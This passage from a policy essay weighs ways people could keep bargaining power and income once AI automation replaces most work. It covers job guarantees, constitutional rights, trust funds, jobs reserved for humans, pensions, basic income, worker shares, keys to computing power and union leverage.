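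Automation strengthens the monetary theorists' case in one respect. If machines had replaced most workers, the government could hire plenty of people without taking them from other employers. But those people would spend their pay on housing, food and electricity, and the supply of land and power might not grow as fast as the supply of software. If it did not, other people would have to consume less. The government could reduce their consumption through taxes or allow inflation to reduce it, and the owners of the machines would have reasons to oppose either.

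### What a legislature could not easily undo

India's Parliament repealed its employment guarantee with an ordinary majority. A constitutional right would be harder to remove, and courts have sometimes enforced such rights against governments. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution's protection of human dignity entitles everyone to a minimum income, and ordered parliament to recalculate benefits. In 2019 it ruled that job centres could cut benefits by no more than 30% when people refused work. The German constitution does not allow parliament to remove the dignity clause by amendment.

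Both rulings concerned money. A judge can order a government to pay a fixed sum much more easily than to provide a job worth having, near where someone lives, under a decent supervisor. One solution would be to pay the full programme wage to anyone who asked for work and didn't get it. Turning people away would then save the government only the cost of benefits and other non-wage expenses. India's allowance for people who weren't given work started at a quarter of the wage, and states rarely paid it.

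Constitutions also need someone to enforce them. Kuwait's constitution gave citizens a right to work and an elected parliament, but the emir suspended the parliament by decree.

A separate fund could protect the money. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced a bill to create a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, which the companies that benefit most from AI would pay into. A later Congress could still close the fund or spend the money on something else. Alaska went further in 1976 by putting its oil fund's principal beyond the legislature's reach, but the yearly dividend to residents had no such protection. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

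An independent fund would also have to be enormous. If it earned 4% a year, it would have to hold $27 trillion to pay for 15 million jobs and $181 trillion to pay for 100 million. Norway's oil fund, the largest of its kind, holds about $2 trillion.

### Work that the law reserves for people

A government could also ban machines from doing certain jobs. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so a law can keep people in work for decades after customers could do the job themselves. But petrol attendants have little bargaining power, because a station can replace one with another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, expect that if legal requirements and other bottlenecks remain strong, people with the remaining scarce abilities could capture most of the gains from AI. A law that let anyone do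 the protected jobs would therefore spread work widely but give workers little bargaining power. Most of that power would go to a licensed few if the law restricted the jobs to them.

Customers would bear the cost. In the worked example, banning the $12 machine would restore the worker's wage to $23, so each hour of work would cost the firm $11 more than with the machine.

Reserving jobs for humans best protects people's political power when those jobs involve force or official authority. If only a human may arrest someone, pass sentence, count votes or fire a weapon, a ruler needs many people to agree before acting against the rest. Hendrycks and his co-authors already recommend that armed forces require explicit human approval for severe attacks, though their reason is the risk of an accidental war. A ruler willing to break the law could still switch to machines, but the switch would be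 visible, and the human officers would still be in their posts when it began. People in an ordinary public jobs programme could not obstruct a government in this way.

### The pensioner test

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep a large public transfer without being able to withhold any labour. Social Security, the US public pension, pays retired and disabled people and their families about 5% of GDP a year, more than the 15-million-job programme would cost. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right in their future benefits, so Congress can cut them at any time, but it has been very reluctant to. When it raised the retirement age in 1983, it spared everyone who was then in their late forties or older.

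Pensioners vote in large numbers, and almost everyone else either expects to draw a pension or has parents who do. People also feel they have earned their pensions. The payments follow a published formula, so a cut is easy to see and no local official can demand a favour in return. A universal job guarantee would have some of these advantages if most workers feared losing their jobs to AI. But it would lack such a formula, because somebody has to choose each project and supervise each worker. A government could also let the jobs get worse without announcing a cut.

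Even pensions can shrink as a share of GDP without a vote. Dynan and colleagues explain that a new American pensioner's benefit depends on past wages across the economy, and afterwards rises only with prices. If AI doubled output but left wages unchanged, pensions would fall from about 5% of GDP to 2.5%, although nobody would receive less than before. Governments have usually acted to keep other kinds of spending in line with national income, but they would have to choose to do so.

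Elections also protect pensions poorly when a government runs out of money. Greece cut them repeatedly after 2010, under several elected governments, because its creditors demanded cuts and it could not issue its own currency. The history of pensions shows that voters can defend a transfer for decades without striking, but the evidence comes only from countries that still needed other people's work.

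### Cash, shares and computing power

Standing's deepest objection to a job guarantee is about freedom. "Having a job is to be in a position of subordination", he writes, and he expects officials to label anyone who turns down a guaranteed job as lazy and then cut their benefits. Hungary's programme did much of this, whereas people in Marienthal could refuse a job without losing money. His objection is therefore strongest against a guarantee that replaces other support, and some American conservatives have welcomed the idea because it could do so. Standing also points out that a great deal of useful work, such as caring for relatives, isn't a job.

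A basic income lets people refuse any job, including a public one. That gives them bargaining power with employers who still need them, and the income would support them during a strike or a long protest. But recipients would hurt only themselves by refusing the payment, and a government could reduce it as easily as any other benefit.

A job guarantee would cost less than a basic income at first, but more once enough people had joined. Sperling puts the cost of a basic income of $1,000 a month for each adult at over $3 trillion a year. At $72,500 a job, a guarantee would exceed that if it employed more than about 41 million people. However, it would pay each participant about four times as much as the basic income, and only the guarantee would produce public services. Korinek and Lockwood cite research finding that a government should tie payments to work only if work has benefits that people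 overlook when deciding whether to work. Their examples include social ties, a structured day and political stability. If workplaces do help people organise, that would be another such benefit, but the experience of the WPA and India's programme suggests that it is not a large one.

Shares are harder to take away because the law treats them as property, and courts in most democracies make governments pay for property they seize. According to Sperling, the richest tenth of American households own 87% of the wealth in the stock market. The Senate HELP Committee's minority staff propose making large corporations give at least 20% of their stock to workers and let them elect at least 45% of the board. With those minimums, workers would still need allies to win a vote, and a highly automated company would have few workers to receive shares. Giving shares to every citizen would avoid the second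 problem, but one person's refusal to vote or decision to sell would still have no effect, and many poor people would probably sell.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a government can share wealth one year and withhold it the next. They suggest that states give each person a key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could switch on or lease to others. People could then withhold something valuable again, as workers now withhold labour. If the keys covered 20% of a country's computing power and half the holders refused to lease theirs, a tenth of the country's computing power would go offline.

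That might be enough to worry a government, but the idea has several weaknesses. The holders would lose their rent for as long as the protest lasted, like strikers without a strike fund. The computers would sit in data centres that a company owned and the state could enter, so the keys would have to be impossible to override. New computers would also dilute the old rights. If total computing power doubled every year and the new machines had no keys, the holders' 20% would fall to 5% in two years. People would need a legal right to a fixed share of all computing power, including whatever companies built later.

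| | What the holder could refuse | Who would lose | How a government could take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed job | The work | People who use the service | Cut funding, offer worse jobs, dismiss people |
| Basic income | Other people's jobs | Employers who still need workers | Cut the payment or let inflation erode it |
| Shares | Votes at company meetings | Managers, if many holders act together | Tax or seize the shares |
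| Key to computing power | Use of the computers | AI companies and their customers, if many refuse | Override the keys or allow computers without them |

Of these four, only computing power would let people stop something the economy needs once their labour is unnecessary. It is also the only one nobody has tried. A country could combine the four, and a basic income would make the others more useful because people could afford to refuse.

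### Bargaining while employers still need people

Each of these protections would be easier to win now than after most people had lost their jobs. *Strike while AI is hot*, a 2026 report from the British think tank IPPR, argues that workers' influence over how firms adopt AI will partly decide who gains from it. Its proposals would require employers to tell staff how they use AI and to consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it. The report also proposes new bargaining rights for unions, workers on company boards, and a levy that would give every worker money to spend on union membership, training or legal help. The levy is appealing partly because it would reach workers with little influence in their own workplaces.

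These measures would help employees bargain over how quickly and on what terms a firm automates. They would help much less once the firm had only a few employees left. Workers who wanted lasting protection would have to use their current bargaining power to win things that do not depend on it, such as a constitutional right, a share in ownership or a ban on automated policing. Another reason to act soon, according to Casar, is that AI companies are already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on elections and will have more to spend as they grow.

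American dockworkers used this kind of leverage in October 2024, when about 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. The following January they also won limits on automation, because no port could have installed enough machines in time to break another strike. The contract containing those limits expires in September 2030.
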